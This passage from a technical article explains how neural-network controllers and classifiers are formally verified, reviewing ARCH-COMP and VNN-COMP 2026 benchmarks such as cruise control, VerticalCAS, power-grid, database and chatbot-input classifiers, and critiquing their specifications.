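The real networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which makes such alternation unlikely. An engineer could also forbid it with another open-loop property, for instance that a strong left turn never directly follows a strong right turn. But such a rule could be dangerous if the intruder turns, and it would still not show that the aircraft stay apart. Whether they do depends on how quickly the advised aircraft responds, what the intruder does and how wrong the sensors can be. A closed-loop analysis has to include all of these, and researchers have attempted one for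 VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbs and descents.

Conversely, a network can violate an open-loop property without causing danger, if the violating inputs never occur or later advisories correct the mistake.

### How to specify a controller

The ranges in a specification should come from operating conditions, such as the speeds an aircraft can fly and the distances its sensors can measure, and should allow for sensor error. For example, Property 1 applies to every intruder at least 55,947 feet (about 17 kilometres) away. If the distance measurement can be wrong by 500 feet, the precondition has to start at 55,447 feet, because the network receives only the measured distance.

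The odd figure of 55,947 feet is probably a round number in the network's scaled inputs. An engineer can defend a limit such as "ten nautical miles, the range at which we stop tracking", but not one chosen because it scales to a neat fraction. The specification should therefore use physical units, and a program should do the scaling. A mistake in units can make a proof almost worthless without causing an error message. For example, three degrees is 0.052 radians, so if somebody enters 0.052 where the tool expects degrees, the proof covers less than 2% of the intended angles.

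A precondition that gives each input its own range usually includes states that cannot occur. This may be true of Property 2, since some of its counterexamples require an intruder to be very far away just after the system has advised a turn, and it is unclear how often a flight would reach such a state. Where a physical law connects two inputs, the precondition can include that law. Each exclusion is an assumption, however, so the finished product should check it while running and switch to a fallback, such as the original lookup table, if a measurement falls outside the proven set.

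The postcondition should describe a decision that an engineer would be willing to take responsibility for, such as "The system does not advise a strong turn." A bound such as "The score stays below 1,500" does not qualify, because the score has no meaning outside the network. The specification also has to name the networks or operating modes it applies to, or verification will produce counterexamples like the three for property 3.

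Finally, a set of specifications needs requirements that favour different outputs, so that no network can satisfy them all by always giving the same advice. A network that always advised strong right would satisfy properties 3, 4 and 5, and one that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy 7 and 8. Whoever writes the specifications can test them on such trivial controllers before running a verifier. If one of the controllers satisfies every specification, a requirement is missing.

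## How is a network verified together with the system it controls?

Closed-loop verification proves a statement about how a system behaves over time, such as "the two cars never get too close". It needs a model of the controlled system, called the plant. The model is usually a differential equation $\dot x = f(x, u)$, which gives the rate of change of the state $x$ under a command $u$. In most benchmarks, the network reads the state at a regular interval, called the control period, computes a command and holds it until the next reading.

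### Following all states at once

The usual method computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, one control period at a time:

1. Enclose the possible states at the start of the period in a set, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, as in an open-loop proof.
3. Carry the set through the differential equation for one period, allowing every command within those bounds, and compare all the states on the way with the specification.
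4. Start the next period from the resulting set.

The enclosure usually includes some states that the system cannot reach. If it contains no unsafe states, the property holds. If it contains any, the result is unknown, and the tool can split the initial set or simulate single runs to look for a real violation.

The difficulty is that the enclosure tends to grow. Take a plant with one state and the equation $\dot x = u$, a control period of 0.1 seconds, and a network that computes $u = -x$. Each period multiplies the state by 0.9, so every run that starts between −1 and 1 shrinks towards zero. A verifier that keeps only intervals knows that $x$ and $u$ both lie between −1 and 1, and concludes that the next state lies between −1.1 and 1.1. The errors compound:

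$$1.1^{50} \approx 117, \qquad 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005.$$

After five seconds the computed limit is 117, although every run is within 0.005 of zero. As in the monotonicity example, this happens because the intervals don't capture that the command depends on the state.

Tools reduce this error by keeping track of the dependence. CROWN-Reach, from the group behind α,β-CROWN, bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state and combines them with Taylor models of the plant (polynomials with an error interval). CORA and JuliaReach use other sets that represent how the variables depend on each other. Some error remains in every control period, and shorter periods mean more of them in the same amount of time. In the CartPole benchmark, a network that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a verifier has to bound the network's output 500 times. Sasaki and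 colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail on the benchmark.

Another option is to replace the differential equation with a formula for the next state. *Closing the Loop* (2026) does this with the forward Euler method, $x_{k+1} = x_k + \delta f(x_k, u_k)$ with time step $\delta$, so that it can apply branch and bound to ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The resulting system can behave differently from the original. For example, an undamped spring oscillates with constant amplitude, but each Euler step multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the amplitude grows by a factor of 2.7 in 20 seconds. A proof about the Euler version therefore applies to the original system only when combined with a bound on this error.

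### The cruise control benchmark

In ARCH-COMP's adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The network commands the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For both cars, the actual acceleration $a$ follows the command $a_c$ with a short lag and a little air drag:

$$\dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

The lead car's acceleration command is −2 m/s² throughout. For five seconds, the gap between the cars must stay at least $10 + 1.4\,v$ metres, where $v$ is the following car's speed.

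The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, so the required gap is initially at most 52.3 metres. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s. Two of the network's five inputs, the set speed and the desired time gap, are constants. In the first period, a verifier bounds the network's output for speeds from 30 to 30.2 m/s, gaps from 79 to 100 metres and relative speeds from 1.8 to 2.2 m/s. It then computes where both cars can be 0.1 seconds later, and repeats this 50 times.

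All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. A rough calculation shows that it demands little of the network. The lead car's acceleration settles at about −2.04 m/s², and after five seconds it is about 21 metres behind where it would have been without braking. Suppose the following car ignores this and keeps driving at 30.2 m/s. In the worst case, the gap after five seconds is

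$$79 + (32 - 30.2) \times 5 - 21 \approx 67 \text{ metres},$$

well above the required 52.3. A car that never brakes therefore satisfies the specification, and would first break the rule after between six and seven seconds. The proof rules out a network that accelerates hard towards the car in front, but it is little evidence that the network brakes in time.

### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

The controllers in the 12 benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives each tool's verdict and its time in seconds. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

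| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | holds, 3.2 | holds, 2.9 | holds, 0.12 | holds, 0.49 |
| Cart on a spring (TORA), stay in a box | holds, 9.0 | holds, 2.9 | – | holds, 66 |
| TORA, reach a goal (two networks) | both hold, 2.4 and 4.7 | both hold, 5.9 and 7.1 | both hold, 0.04 each | both hold, 0.12 and 0.15 |
| Unicycle | holds, 8.0 | holds, 11 | – | holds, 7.1 |
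| VerticalCAS, average pilot (four cases) | 2 hold, 2 fail, under 0.3 each | 2 hold, 2 fail, under 0.4 each | – | 2 hold, 2 fail, under 0.1 each |
| VerticalCAS, worst pilot (four cases) | 1 holds, 3 fail, under 0.2 each | 1 holds, 3 fail, under 0.3 each | – | – |
| Single pendulum | holds, 4.1 | holds, 0.65 | fails, 0.03 | holds, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | unknown, 5.6 | holds, 67 | – | holds, 825 |
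| Double pendulum, more robust network | fails, 5.6 | fails, 1.2 | – | fails, 0.39 |
| Airplane | fails, 6.8 | fails, 6.1 | – | fails, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | holds, 5.2 | holds, 3.2 | conflicting, 0.92 | holds, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | holds, 33 | holds, 3,466 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard network | holds, 412 | holds, 135 | – | – |
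| Navigation, robust network | holds, 2.3 | holds, 22 | holds, 33 | holds, 7.6 |
| CartPole | holds for smaller initial set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

CROWN-Reach's "Balancing" entry is almost certainly the CartPole benchmark. The "more robust" double pendulum network fails and the less robust one succeeds, but the "more robust" network has to meet a tighter specification.

Only docking and CartPole remain unsettled on their full initial sets. The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, and the main progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the less robust double pendulum network, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also lists a fifth tool, NNV, which did not take part in 2026.

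All tools ran on the same server, but they did not always solve the same problem. Because immrax cannot model a command that is held constant between samples, it assumes that the network updates the command continuously. On the single pendulum, it found a run that enters the safe range too late, while the other three tools proved the property for the sampled controller. Both verdicts can be right because they concern different systems. For attitude control, the results table lists a violation for immrax, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

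The initial sets also differ between tools. CORA's CartPole proof covers 40% of the original range in each of four dimensions, or $0.4^4 \approx 2.6\%$ of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for ranges a hundredth as wide in six dimensions, or $0.01^6 = 10^{-12}$ of the volume. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full set, but had to split the set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour.

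These problems have no standard file format, and their specifications are currently kept in a plain text file, which can lead to misreadings. For example, the system in the attitude benchmark must avoid an unsafe set, according to its description, but the stated aim is to show that this specification does not hold, and three tools proved that it does. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a format like VNN-LIB that would also include the plant, the control period and the type of property.

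### Collision avoidance, docking and navigation

VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots on climbs and descents. It has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, and issues an advisory every second. The pilot then chooses an acceleration from a short list that depends on the advisory. In the benchmark, the aircraft is descending at one of four rates, and an intruder in level flight starts 129 to 133 feet below it. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whatever the pilot chooses.

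The tools simplified the pilot's behavior by assuming either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. A violation under either assumption also violates the original specification. However, a proof under the second assumption does not cover every pilot, because a different acceleration can change later advisories.

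Some violations are not caused by the networks. The aircraft can descend only 29 to 33 feet before entering the forbidden band, and the strongest climb in the model accelerates it upwards at a third of gravity, about 10.7 ft/s². Even if the pilot starts this climb at once, the aircraft keeps descending for a while. The table shows the largest further descent at any of the one-second checks.

| Initial descent rate | Further descent at best | Average pilot | Worst pilot |
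|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | 17.5 ft | holds | holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | 23.5 ft | holds | fails |
| 25.5 ft/s | 29.5 ft | fails | fails |
| 28.5 ft/s | 37.2 ft | fails | fails |

At 28.5 ft/s, no advisory can keep the aircraft out of the band, and at 25.5 ft/s none can if the intruder starts 129 feet below. Therefore, no controller could satisfy the whole specification. Only the failure at 22.5 ft/s could be due to the networks or the pilot's slow response.

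The forbidden band is also stricter than the definition of a near mid-air collision, which requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well. In this scenario they are still 15 to 24 seconds from meeting. The description also gets the units wrong in advisories such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound and must mean feet per minute. A tool that used the figure literally would never treat the pilot as having complied and would keep the aircraft accelerating.

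In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must slow down as it gets closer. Its speed must stay below $0.2 + 0.002054\,d$ metres per second for 40 seconds, where $d$ is the distance in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to the nonlinear specification. The initial set probably contributes as well. At its nearest corner, 99 metres away, the spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 m/s, and the limit is 0.403 m/s. An enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 2% therefore exceeds the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial velocities, which left a margin of about 0.2 m/s.

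In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and end in a goal region. The benchmark includes two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained network about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 25 pieces for the set-trained network and 640 for the ordinary one, and immrax and JuliaReach verified only the set-trained network. Developers who want a proof can therefore gain more from changing the training than from using a faster verifier, provided that the network still controls the robot well enough.

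### Certificates instead of reachable sets

A certificate replaces the step-by-step computation with a function of the state and a condition on a single step. If the condition holds everywhere in a region, it holds at all future times by induction.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves stability. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreases whenever the system takes a step. In the simple example above, where each period multiplies the state by 0.9, one can choose $V(x) = |x|$. The change in one step is

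$$V(0.9x) - V(x) = -0.1\,|x|.$$

For all states with $0.01 \le |x| \le 1$, the function $V$ decreases by at least 0.001 per period, so every run from there eventually gets within 0.01 of the goal. An engineer can combine the plant, the controller and $V$ into one network that computes the change in $V$ over one period, then use an ordinary verifier to find an upper bound on that change. A single query then gives a result that interval enclosures could no longer establish after a few periods. The query excludes the states closest to the goal, where the decrease becomes too small to prove, and showing that runs stay near the goal takes a further check.

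The VNN-COMP benchmark LSNC-ReLU applies this idea to a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Ladner and colleagues describe its input regions as random rings $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. Proving stability in the whole region would require rings that cover it without gaps. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, 68 as unsat and 12 as sat. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any instance unsat, and no other tool scored a point. The network has 275 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as an ACAS Xu network, so parameter counts can be a poor guide to difficulty.

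The benchmark's proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that they had trained to imitate them. This removes sines and cosines from the query, and more verifiers can read it. The proof, however, concerns the imitation, and the benchmark includes no bound on the difference. Suppose that the learned model's next state is wrong by at most $e$, and that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

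$$V(x^+_{\text{true}}) \le V(x^+_{\text{model}}) + L e,$$

and the proof carries over to the real equations wherever the proven decrease is larger than $Le$. With $L = 2$ and $e = 0.01$, the specification would have to demand a decrease of more than 0.02. Somebody also has to prove the bound $e$ over the whole region, which brings the sines and cosines back, although in a separate and simpler problem.

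A safety certificate proves that a system never enters a forbidden state. Let $h(x) \le 0$ mark the states that the certificate declares safe, and let $c(x) \le 0$ be the actual safety constraint. With $x^+$ for the next state, the two conditions in their usual form are

$$h(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow c(x) \le 0, \qquad h(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow h(x^+) \le 0.$$

Constraint satisfaction and forward invariance are different properties. Consider a car that approaches a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². The constraint is that the distance $d$ to the wall stays positive, but a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies it and will still crash. Under the certificate $h = v^2/10 - d$, a state is safe only if $h \le 0$, meaning that the car's braking distance is at most $d$. At 20 m/s, the braking distance is 40 metres. A car that starts braking 40 metres from the wall travels 17.5 metres in the first second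 and slows to 15 m/s. The remaining 22.5 metres equal its new braking distance, so the state is still safe.

Each network in the cersyve benchmark already includes the plant, the controller and the constraint, and the input region is the entire bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 instances, six as unsat and six as sat. Each task has two networks, one with an early version of the certificate and one with a fine-tuned version, so the even split may mean that the early versions fail and the fine-tuned ones hold.

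A certificate can get a sat verdict even when the system is safe, because the certificate function may be badly chosen or the violating state may be one that the system never reaches. A certificate that declares no state safe meets both conditions trivially, so a benchmark should also record how much of the state space each certificate declares safe.

Certificates suit neural network verifiers because checking them involves only one step of the plant, and they cover unlimited time. But finding a certificate function is often harder than checking it. Reachability analysis needs no such function and gives a direct answer for a particular set of starting states, but usually only up to a fixed time.

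### The new cruise control benchmark in VNN-COMP

In 2026, VNN-COMP added a cruise control benchmark, adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, which has one network and a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance. Its specifications have no published description, but "non linear" probably means that they include products of variables, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows.

A safety certificate for a car leads naturally to such products. Let $w$ be the speed at which the car closes in on a vehicle ahead that keeps a constant speed, $d$ the gap, $b$ the strongest braking, $y$ the commanded acceleration and $\delta$ the control period. If the braking distance fits now, so that $w^2 \le 2bd$, it should also fit one period later:

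$$(w + y\delta)^2 \le 2b\,\big(d - w\delta - \tfrac{1}{2} y \delta^2\big).$$

This condition multiplies an input by an output and squares both. Under full braking ($y = -b$), it reduces to $w^2 \le 2bd$, so at least one command always satisfies it. It is unknown whether the benchmark uses this condition, but the condition shows how a property of the closed loop can become a query about a single run of the network.

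α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, 34 as unsat and 16 as sat. Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled 49, with 32 unsat and 17 sat. Since they report 17 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN only 16, the tools must disagree on at least one instance. None of them received a penalty. Under the competition's rules, this can happen only if the disputed counterexample violates the property within a numerical tolerance of 0.0001, so the instance is a borderline case.

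### How to specify a closed loop

The initial set should come from situations in which the controller has to take over. Some controller must be able to satisfy the specification from every state in that set, a condition VerticalCAS does not meet. The specification should also pass the test with trivial controllers, which the cruise control specification fails. If a tool succeeds only on a smaller set, the results should report what fraction of the original set it covers.

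Specifications should state how disturbances may change over time. The unicycle benchmark adds a small error to the vehicle's acceleration and gives the error's range. JuliaReach treats the error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes over time. Other people's behaviour is also a disturbance. The lead car in ARCH-COMP always brakes at the same moderate rate, but an emergency stop on a dry road can be four times as hard. A stronger specification would let the lead car choose any acceleration within a range at any time.

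The time horizon has to be long enough for the danger to develop. Five seconds is too short for the cruise control scenario, and 40 seconds of docking covers only about 20 metres of an approach that is at least 99 metres long. Reachability analysis can remove the time limit in some cases. If all reachable states at the end of the horizon lie inside the initial set, and the plant and disturbances keep following the same rules, the same proof covers the next horizon, and so on indefinitely.

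The specification can include model error as another disturbance, $\dot x = f(x, u) + d$, with a limit on $d$. For example, the cruise control model has no hills. On a 3-degree downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² to the following car's acceleration. If the network did not correct for this, then over five seconds the gap would shrink by about 6 metres and the required gap would grow by 3.5 metres. Engineers can estimate the limit on $d$ from recorded drives, and the finished car should check while driving that the limit still holds. The model should also include computation delays, because in the single pendulum benchmark the timing of commands can change the verification result.

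Finally, a specification needs liveness, the requirement that the system eventually does its job. Without it, a car could meet the specification by braking to a standstill and staying there, since that keeps a safe gap to the traffic ahead. "Eventually" is difficult to check over a finite horizon, so a deadline is more practical, as in the TORA, unicycle and navigation benchmarks. For cruise control, the specification could require the car to be back within 1 m/s of its set speed 30 seconds after the road ahead clears.

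## How are networks for maintenance, power grids, computer systems and text specified?

For networks not used for control, specifications must come from a source other than equations of motion. Four VNN-COMP benchmarks base theirs on engineers' knowledge of wear, the physics of power grids, the rules of computer systems and the meaning of sentences. Ladner and colleagues report how the 2026 verifiers performed on them.

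| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Best result in 2026 | Tools that settled at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | 3 | 62 | 45 hold, 17 fail | 7 |
| ml4acopf | 9 | 69 | 62 hold, 6 fail, 1 unsettled | 2 |
| NN4Sys | 11 | 194 | 194 hold | 2 |
| safeNLP | 2 | 1,080 | 418 hold, 662 fail | 3 |

The best tools settle nearly everything here, so the value of these benchmarks now depends mostly on what their specifications mean.

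### Remaining life of aircraft parts

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time a part such as a bearing or a pump has left before it needs repair or replacement. With a good estimate, an airline can service parts when their condition requires it rather than at fixed intervals. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied three convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters along the data) for estimating RUL. Each takes a window of sensor measurements from successive times, 400 to 800 numbers, and returns one estimate. The networks learned from recordings of mechanical wear during flight.

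The proposers describe three kinds of property in words. In formulas, a natural reading is as follows, where $x$ is a window from the test data, $S$ is the set of inputs that may change, and all other inputs stay fixed:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Robustness:}\quad & |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta |x_i| \text{ for } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \gamma,\\
\text{Monotonicity:}\quad & x_i \le x'_i \le (1+\delta)\,x_i \text{ for } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \le f(x),\\
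\text{If-then:}\quad & a \le x' \le b \;\Rightarrow\; l \le f(x') \le u.
\end{aligned}
$$

For robustness, $\delta$ is between 5% and 40%, and between 2 and 16 inputs change. For monotonicity, the shift is between 5% and 20%. The formula assumes positive readings that rise with wear, such as vibration. The if-then properties state an expected range of remaining life for given ranges of measurements, and they are harder to prove when the input ranges are wider.

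The monotonicity property is local, which makes it easier to check but also weaker. Because $x$ is fixed, $f(x)$ is a known number, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network instead of two. Suppose the network estimates 500 hours at the reference point, and vibration then rises by 5%, 10% and 15%. If the new estimates are 450, 400 and 480 hours, the network satisfies the property because all three are below 500, even though the estimate rises by 80 hours between the last two as the bearing gets worse.

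The robustness property covers small disturbances better than sensor faults. If a window holds 40 readings from each of 10 sensors, one drifting sensor affects 40 of the 400 inputs, but the benchmark changes at most 16. The limit $\gamma$ is also the same for increases and decreases in the estimate. An estimate that is too low wastes part of a bearing's life, while one that is too high may leave a worn bearing in service. A specification could therefore allow larger decreases than increases.

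People who knew the equipment probably helped choose the properties. In *Benchmark*, their description of the problem, Kirov and Rollini (2024) thank two people for the bearing data and for feedback on the estimator "and its properties".

A regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has also examined this application. In April 2023, it published a joint report with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for "learning assurance", EASA's term for the evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. According to the agency's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they tried these methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground. They concluded that formal methods can help to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of key certification objectives. The benchmark's robustness property fits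 the robustness aim, and its monotonicity and if-then properties fit the aim of compliance with intended behaviour.

The benchmark doesn't cover the stability of the learning algorithm, which EASA mentions alongside the stability of the trained model in its announcement of the report. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data lead to a similar network. An engineer could test this by training two networks on slightly different data and using a verifier to try to prove that their estimates stay within, say, 20 hours of each other. Such a proof would cover only those two networks, not others the algorithm might produce.

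The joint report recommends no particular tool, and EASA lists scalability as an open challenge. The RUL benchmark no longer tests scalability. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) already lists the same three kinds of property with the same ranges, and by 2026 seven tools settled every instance, one of them (nnenum) without a graphics processor. The small number of changing inputs probably helps, since it keeps input splitting practical.

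### Set points for a power grid

Grid operators must decide how much power each generator produces as demand changes. The AC optimal power flow problem (ACOPF) is to find the cheapest generator outputs and voltages that supply every load and stay within equipment limits. Solving it exactly takes time, so researchers train networks to predict the solution. The networks in ml4acopf, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, take as input the active and reactive power that each load draws. Active power does the useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and affects the voltage. Each load has two inputs, so the networks have 22 to 402 inputs for 11 to 201 loads.

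The benchmark does not ask whether the prediction is close to the optimal solution. It asks how badly the prediction can violate the constraints of the problem:

- **Power balance:** the net power at each junction equals the flow into the lines connected to it.
- **Thermal limits:** no line carries more power than it can take.
- **Generation limits:** every generator stays within its range of active and reactive power.
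- **Voltage limits:** every voltage stays within its range.

Let $\bar d$ be a load profile with a known feasible solution, $f(d)$ the network's prediction for loads $d$, and $h_k$ the violation of constraint type $k$. If every load may change by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the specification has the form

$$|d_i - \bar d_i| \le \varepsilon\,|\bar d_i| \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; h_k(d, f(d)) \le \gamma_k.$$

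The tolerance $\gamma_k$ is necessary because a network that approximates a solution will rarely balance the grid exactly. A single line shows how sensitive the balance is. Ignoring the line's capacitance, the active power that flows from junction $i$ to junction $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = g v_i^2 - v_i v_j\,(g \cos\theta + b \sin\theta),$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the voltages, $\theta$ is the difference between their phase angles, and $g$ and $b$ are constants of the line. Take $g = 0$, $b = -10$ and both voltages equal to 1, in the scaled units that power engineers use. The flow is then $10\sin\theta$. An angle of 0.1 radians delivers 0.998 units, almost exactly enough for a load of 1. If the network predicts 0.09 radians, the line delivers 0.899 units, and a tenth of the load has no supply. An error of 0.01 radians looks harmless in the output but not in the power balance.

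The verified network includes these constraint equations, so a verifier has to bound their sines, cosines and squares as well as the ReLUs. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48, PyRAT 40, and every other tool fewer than 20.

An engineer can guarantee two of the four constraints, the generation and voltage limits, without a verifier by adding a final layer that maps each predicted value into its permitted range. Such a layer can't guarantee the power balance or the thermal limits, because these depend on several predictions and on the loads at once.

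The loads are the least realistic part. Every input varies independently, which the proposers admit does not exactly match physical laws. Real loads tend to move together, for instance on a cold evening, and a motor that draws more active power usually draws more reactive power too. But the box allows one district's demand to rise while its neighbour's falls, or reactive power to rise while active power falls.

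The original profile $\bar d$, at the centre of the box, has a known feasible solution, but some other loads in the box may have none. If the generators can supply 100 megawatts and the original profile needs 97, raising every load by 5% brings demand to about 102. Any prediction must then break some constraint, and if the tolerance does not cover the shortfall, every network fails.

A better precondition would separate the common movement from local differences:

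$$d_i = \bar d_i\,(1 + s + e_i), \qquad |s| \le 0.2, \quad |e_i| \le 0.02.$$

Here $s$ raises or lowers all loads together, and $e_i$ adds a small deviation to each one. Using the same $s$ and $e_i$ for a load's active and reactive power would keep their ratio fixed. A plain box would have to let every input vary by 22% to include these cases, and would add many combinations that never occur in a grid. The limits on $s$ and $e_i$ should come from demand records, and the tolerance from what operators can correct. The benchmark's proposers instead tuned both the load changes and the tolerance against a simple attack. Verifiers still found counterexamples on six instances.

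A network could satisfy all four constraints and still run an expensive generator while a cheap one stands idle, so a fuller specification would also limit how far the solution's cost can exceed the optimum.

### Databases and video streaming

The α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern University derived the NN4Sys specifications from the behavior of the algorithms that the networks replace. Two networks look up database records, four estimate how many rows a query will return, and five choose the resolution of streamed video.

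A learned index receives a key, such as a customer number, and predicts the position of the matching record. For each interval of keys $[a_j, b_j]$, the specification gives an interval of allowed positions:

$$a_j \le k \le b_j \;\Rightarrow\; l_j \le f(k) \le u_j.$$

The bound is useful because the database searches near the predicted position. If the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, the record lies among 201 candidates, and a binary search finds it in at most eight comparisons. Without a prediction, searching a million records would take about 20 comparisons.

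A program can establish this bound for the keys already in the database without a verifier, by running the network on each one and recording the largest error. A proof is useful for the keys in between, which matter when someone searches for a missing record or asks for all records above a certain value.

The benchmark replaces the learned index's original tree of models with a single larger network. The typical fault of a tree is that the first model sends a key to the wrong branch, and a proof about the single network cannot reveal this fault. According to *NN4SysBench*, the inventors of the learned index ended up using linear models, which run faster than neural networks. The network that the benchmark verifies is therefore part of neither the original tree nor the final implementation.

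VNN-LIB 2.0 might make the replacement unnecessary. Because it allows several networks in one query, an author can write a query for each branch. Each query feeds the same key to the first network and the branch network, requires the first network's output to lie in the range that selects that branch, and tests whether the branch's prediction error can exceed the bound. If no branch has a counterexample, the whole tree meets the bound.

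The row estimates come with the clearest relational property of the four benchmarks. Everyone aged 25 to 35 is also aged 20 to 40, so a query for the wider range can never return fewer rows:

$$q \subseteq q' \;\Rightarrow\; f(q) \le f(q').$$

This property follows from the meaning of a query and holds for every database. The accompanying error bound can become outdated, because it compares the estimate with the true number of rows, which changes whenever the data do. Finding that number requires running the query. Both properties matter more for speed than for correctness, because the database uses the estimate only to plan the query.

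The project has three requirements for the video network. It should not choose the lowest resolution under good download conditions or the highest under bad ones, and better conditions should not lead to a worse choice. The first requirement is weak, since a network that always picks the second-lowest of the six resolutions satisfies it. The researchers removed the video network's final layers, which turn scores into probabilities and select the highest. Removing them loses nothing, because the order of the scores already determines the choice.

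α,β-CROWN proved all 194 competition instances, and no tool found a counterexample. A program that answered "unsat" every time would therefore receive full marks. The reason may lie in the training, since *NN4SysBench* describes a loop of training and verification for the index and row-estimation networks. Such a loop is a sensible way to build a reliable network, but it leaves a benchmark with little chance of showing a fault.

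The tasks outside the competition include networks that control how fast a computer sends data. One requirement is that better conditions lead to at least as large an increase in speed as worse ones. Another is that the speed eventually rises when conditions change from bad to good. On both tested networks, α,β-CROWN and Marabou found counterexamples in all ten instances of each requirement. Two simpler rules are that the network must not slow down under good conditions and must not speed up under bad ones. One network satisfied the first rule in every tested case but violated the second in every case. The other violated the first in every case and the second in four of ten.

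Another requirement, for a network that schedules jobs on a shared cluster, is that users must not be able to get their jobs scheduled earlier by requesting more resources. Otherwise, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their needs. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this property for eight of ten instances, found a counterexample for one and ran out of time on the last, while Marabou neither proved nor disproved it for any. The property is based on how people would exploit the system and could not be obtained from labelled examples.

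Some requirements are simpler to enforce outside the network. A learned Bloom filter tests whether an item belongs to a stored set, and it must never miss a stored item. The original design guarantees this without a proof about the network by adding a small conventional filter that catches any stored item the network misses.

### Questions to chatbots

The two safeNLP classifiers are meant to screen what people type before a chatbot answers. One works on questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which European Union legislation requires chatbots to disclose when asked. The other works on medical questions, where a careless answer could cause harm. The proposers, Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Tanvi Dinkar, chose these datasets because earlier studies had mostly used film reviews, whose link to safety is unclear.

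A sentence has no pixels to change by a small amount, so the proposers built each input region from rewordings:

1. Start with a sentence of the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate versions with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase the whole sentence.
3. Turn every version into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a language model made for this purpose. In the benchmark, each vector has 30 numbers, called an embedding.
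4. Record the smallest and largest value of each number. These limits form the smallest box that contains all the versions.

If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the versions, $e$ is the embedding and $z$ is any vector, the specification is

$$\min_j e(s_j)_i \le z_i \le \max_j e(s_j)_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 30 \;\Rightarrow\; f_{\text{pos}}(z) > f_{\text{neg}}(z).$$

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and two tools settled every instance. The tools found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes, although the proposers had trained the networks against attacks inside such boxes. Only positive sentences have specifications, so a classifier that labels every sentence positive would satisfy all 1,080 specifications. A proof is therefore useful only alongside the classifier's error rate on negative sentences or similar specifications for them.

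### From a box of vectors back to sentences

For text, a box of embedding vectors does not correspond exactly to a set of sentences. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap, and it makes both proofs and counterexamples harder to interpret.

The box contains too much. In two dimensions, the smallest box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), which may be far from anything that either sentence means. With 30 dimensions the effect is extreme. If the vectors with the right meaning formed a ball that just touched every side of a cube, the ball would fill only

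$$\frac{\pi^{15}}{15!\;2^{30}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

of the cube's volume. A counterexample from the rest may correspond to no sentence at all. The 662 failures are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers misread actual questions.

The box also contains too little, because a new rewording can fall outside it. Suppose that new and old versions come from the same source. Among $n + 1$ values of one coordinate, the newest is the smallest or the largest with probability $2/(n+1)$. If the 30 coordinates were independent, a new version would land in the box with probability

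$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{30}.$$

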